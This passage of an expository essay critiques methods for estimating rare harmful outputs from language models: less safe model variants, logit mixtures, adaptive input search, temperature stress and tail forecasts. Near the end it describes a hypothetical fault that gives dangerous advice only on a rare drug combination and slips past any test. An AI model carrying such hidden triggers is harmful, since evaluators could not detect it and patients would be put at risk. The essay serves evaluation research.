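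The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison excludes every request for which none of the 10,000 samples was harmful, and such a method is most needed for those requests. For one request, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully. Even 10,000 harmless answers would show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000, which is about 60 million times higher.

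An estimate for one wording of a request can also be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the riskiest rewording it was 28%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern, with 11 of 100 requests producing a harmful answer within 100 tries in their original wording and 61 in their riskiest.

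They then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both groups. Their formula also uses the measured distribution without extending it, so it can't predict a probability higher than the highest one measured.

### Approaching the original model in steps

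Another method also uses a less safe version of the model, but moves gradually from it to the original. A language model turns raw scores, called *logits*, into token probabilities. The method averages the two models' logits, with a weight of α on the original and 1 − α on the less safe version, and samples answers from the mixture. At α = 1, the mixture is the original model. As α rises, the mixture complies with harmful requests less often, and once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm often falls roughly linearly with α.

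Suppose the mixture complies with a harmful request 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6. The line then predicts 0.1% at α = 0.8 and 0.01% for the original model. A few hundred samples can measure the first two rates roughly, but the same number from the original model would probably include no compliant responses.

On Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, this method ranked requests as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many outputs, and better than importance sampling. The test used requests the model had not complied with in 100 tries, and measured how well each method separated those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from the rest. A method can rank requests well and still estimate every rate too high or too low, so the factor of 30 doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are.

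The line can also give a wrong estimate if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the hospital's language model recommends the wrong drug for a certain patient once in a million answers, and wrongly sends the patient home once in 100,000. The less safe version often recommends the wrong drug but almost never sends the patient home. Mixing in more of it makes only the wrong-drug answers more common. The line therefore gives an estimate of 1 in a million, although the original model's true rate of dangerous advice is 11 in a million. Training the less safe version to fail more might not help, because it could raise the score of the most common mistake so much that the model rarely made any other.

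One proposed remedy is to limit how many times more likely the mixture can make any token than the original model does. These limits multiply over an answer, so a limit of 2 on each of 100 tokens would still allow a factor of 2^100. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole answer. If that limit is 1,000 and the mixture gives dangerous advice 10% of the time, then the original model gives it at least once in 10,000 answers on average.

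This guarantee works in only one direction. Finding no dangerous advice from the capped mixture doesn't put an upper limit on how often the original model gives it, because the mixture may not make the original's own mistakes any more common. The cap is also a way of choosing which model to sample from, so it fits importance sampling more naturally than extrapolation. It isn't clear whether the logarithms of the rates would still follow a straight line under a cap.

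### Searching a large set of inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for rare failures across many inputs rather than across many outputs from one input. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They turned the names and numbers in nine school maths problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three language models answered each version several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

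The failures often clustered around particular values. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. The search first draws every value of each variable equally often. After each round, it makes the values that appeared in failures more likely. After ten rounds, it mixes in some uniform sampling and uses importance weights to estimate the overall failure rate.

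The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. But with the most answers per vote and the least uniform sampling, the median saving over 17 combinations of model and problem was only 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no saving.

A round with no failures leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, so the np limit applies in full until the search finds its first failure. Kim and colleagues left nine combinations out of their efficiency tests because about 100,000 versions had produced no failures. The lowest failure rate they measured was 1.7 in 10,000, or 17 times the five-nines rate.

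For the combinations with no failures, the reported upper limit on the failure rate is 0.00053%, which would meet the five-nines standard. That limit would be correct for a million independent checks, but these checks reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions. With 100,000 independent checks, the limit would be 0.0053%, which does not meet the standard.

### Checking the direction and shape of the tail

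Manufacturers heat electronic parts to make them fail sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapted this idea to language models by repeating the same prompts at different settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The failure rate of Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, as one might expect. But in a comparison of four models, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

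Most of gpt-oss-20b's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, and only 1.3% of its answers were harmful. Broadwater counted failures at each temperature and did not extrapolate from one to another. An extrapolation that assumed a higher temperature always causes more failures would have got the direction wrong for this model. A method that relies on stress therefore needs evidence that the stress makes the kind of failure being estimated more common.

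*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the data have a suitable tail before extrapolating. It studies programs that handle secrets such as passwords. If a program does more work for one secret than for another, an attacker may be able to learn about the secret from the program's running time. A fuzzer searches for the pair of secrets with the largest difference in work, and the paper uses extreme value theory to predict how much larger that difference would become if the fuzzer kept running.

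Baez and colleagues wait until the largest differences are no more spread out than they would be in an exponential tail, then estimate a shape parameter. If it is negative, the differences have a maximum. If it is zero, they have no maximum, but larger differences become exponentially rarer. If it is positive, very large differences are too common for a reliable forecast, and the method reports only the largest found so far.

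Passing the first test doesn't guarantee a good forecast. For a password check in Apache WSS4J, a security library, the data passed after 3,226 inputs, when the largest difference was 69 instructions. The forecast for the next 1,000 inputs was 43, with an interval from 36 to 50, but the fuzzer found a difference of 84. The forecast for the next 20,000 inputs was better, at 73 with an interval from 48 to 99, and the fuzzer found 96. One likely reason the first forecast was too low is that the fuzzer builds on its best finds, so its later inputs come from a different distribution than its earlier ones. On larger Java libraries, the forecasts were 33% to 207% too high.

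### Faults that leave no trace

Suppose the hospital's language model gives dangerous advice whenever a record contains a particular combination of drugs, which one patient in a million takes. On every other record, it calculates the same probabilities as a model without the fault. A test on 3,000 random records will almost certainly miss the combination. Every score, weight and fitted line will then be the same for both models, so no calculation from the results can distinguish them.

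Each method fills the gap in the data with an assumption that this fault violates or that the test can't check.

| Method | Assumption that replaces the missing data |
|---|---|
| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | The worst untested queries lie on the line through the ten worst tested ones |
| Unsafe version, by Angell and colleagues | The unsafe version often produces the harmful answers that the original can give |
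| Mixture of two models | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line all the way to the original model |
| Learned search by Kim and colleagues | Undiscovered failures share values with failures already found |
| Higher temperature | The stress makes every important kind of failure more common |
| Tail forecast by Baez and colleagues | Later inputs come from the same distribution as earlier ones, and the tail keeps its shape |

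If the test includes a patient who takes the combination, the model gives dangerous advice on the first try, so no special method is needed. These methods are most useful when a developer already knows which request to worry about and the model seldom answers it badly. Even then, the estimate applies only to that wording, and the rewording experiment shows how much a small change can matter.

Some rare faults can be detected through their effects on more common cases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes just one of the two drugs, and the model gives dangerous advice on those patients' records once in 1,000 answers instead of once in a million. A test on 3,000 records would include about three of these patients. With enough answers to each record, those three would stand out, and physicians who looked for what they had in common might find the drug.

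Confident errors are difficult for these methods even when they aren't especially rare, because the confidence cutoff removes the middle of the scale they extrapolate along. For the hospital's original classifier, a single check by a physician is enough to measure the total probability that the classifier assigned to wrong labels. With a 99% cutoff, this total is at most 1% if the prediction is right and at least 99% if it is wrong. After 3,000 checks that found no errors, every measured total is therefore at most 1%, and a forecast has to extrapolate from there to 99% or more, with no confident predictions possible in between.

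The hospital could extrapolate from errors in less confident predictions. This would require assuming that confident errors are the extreme end of a range that includes less confident ones. That may be true of some errors, but the classifier that has learned only colour may make only confident mistakes about white dogs.
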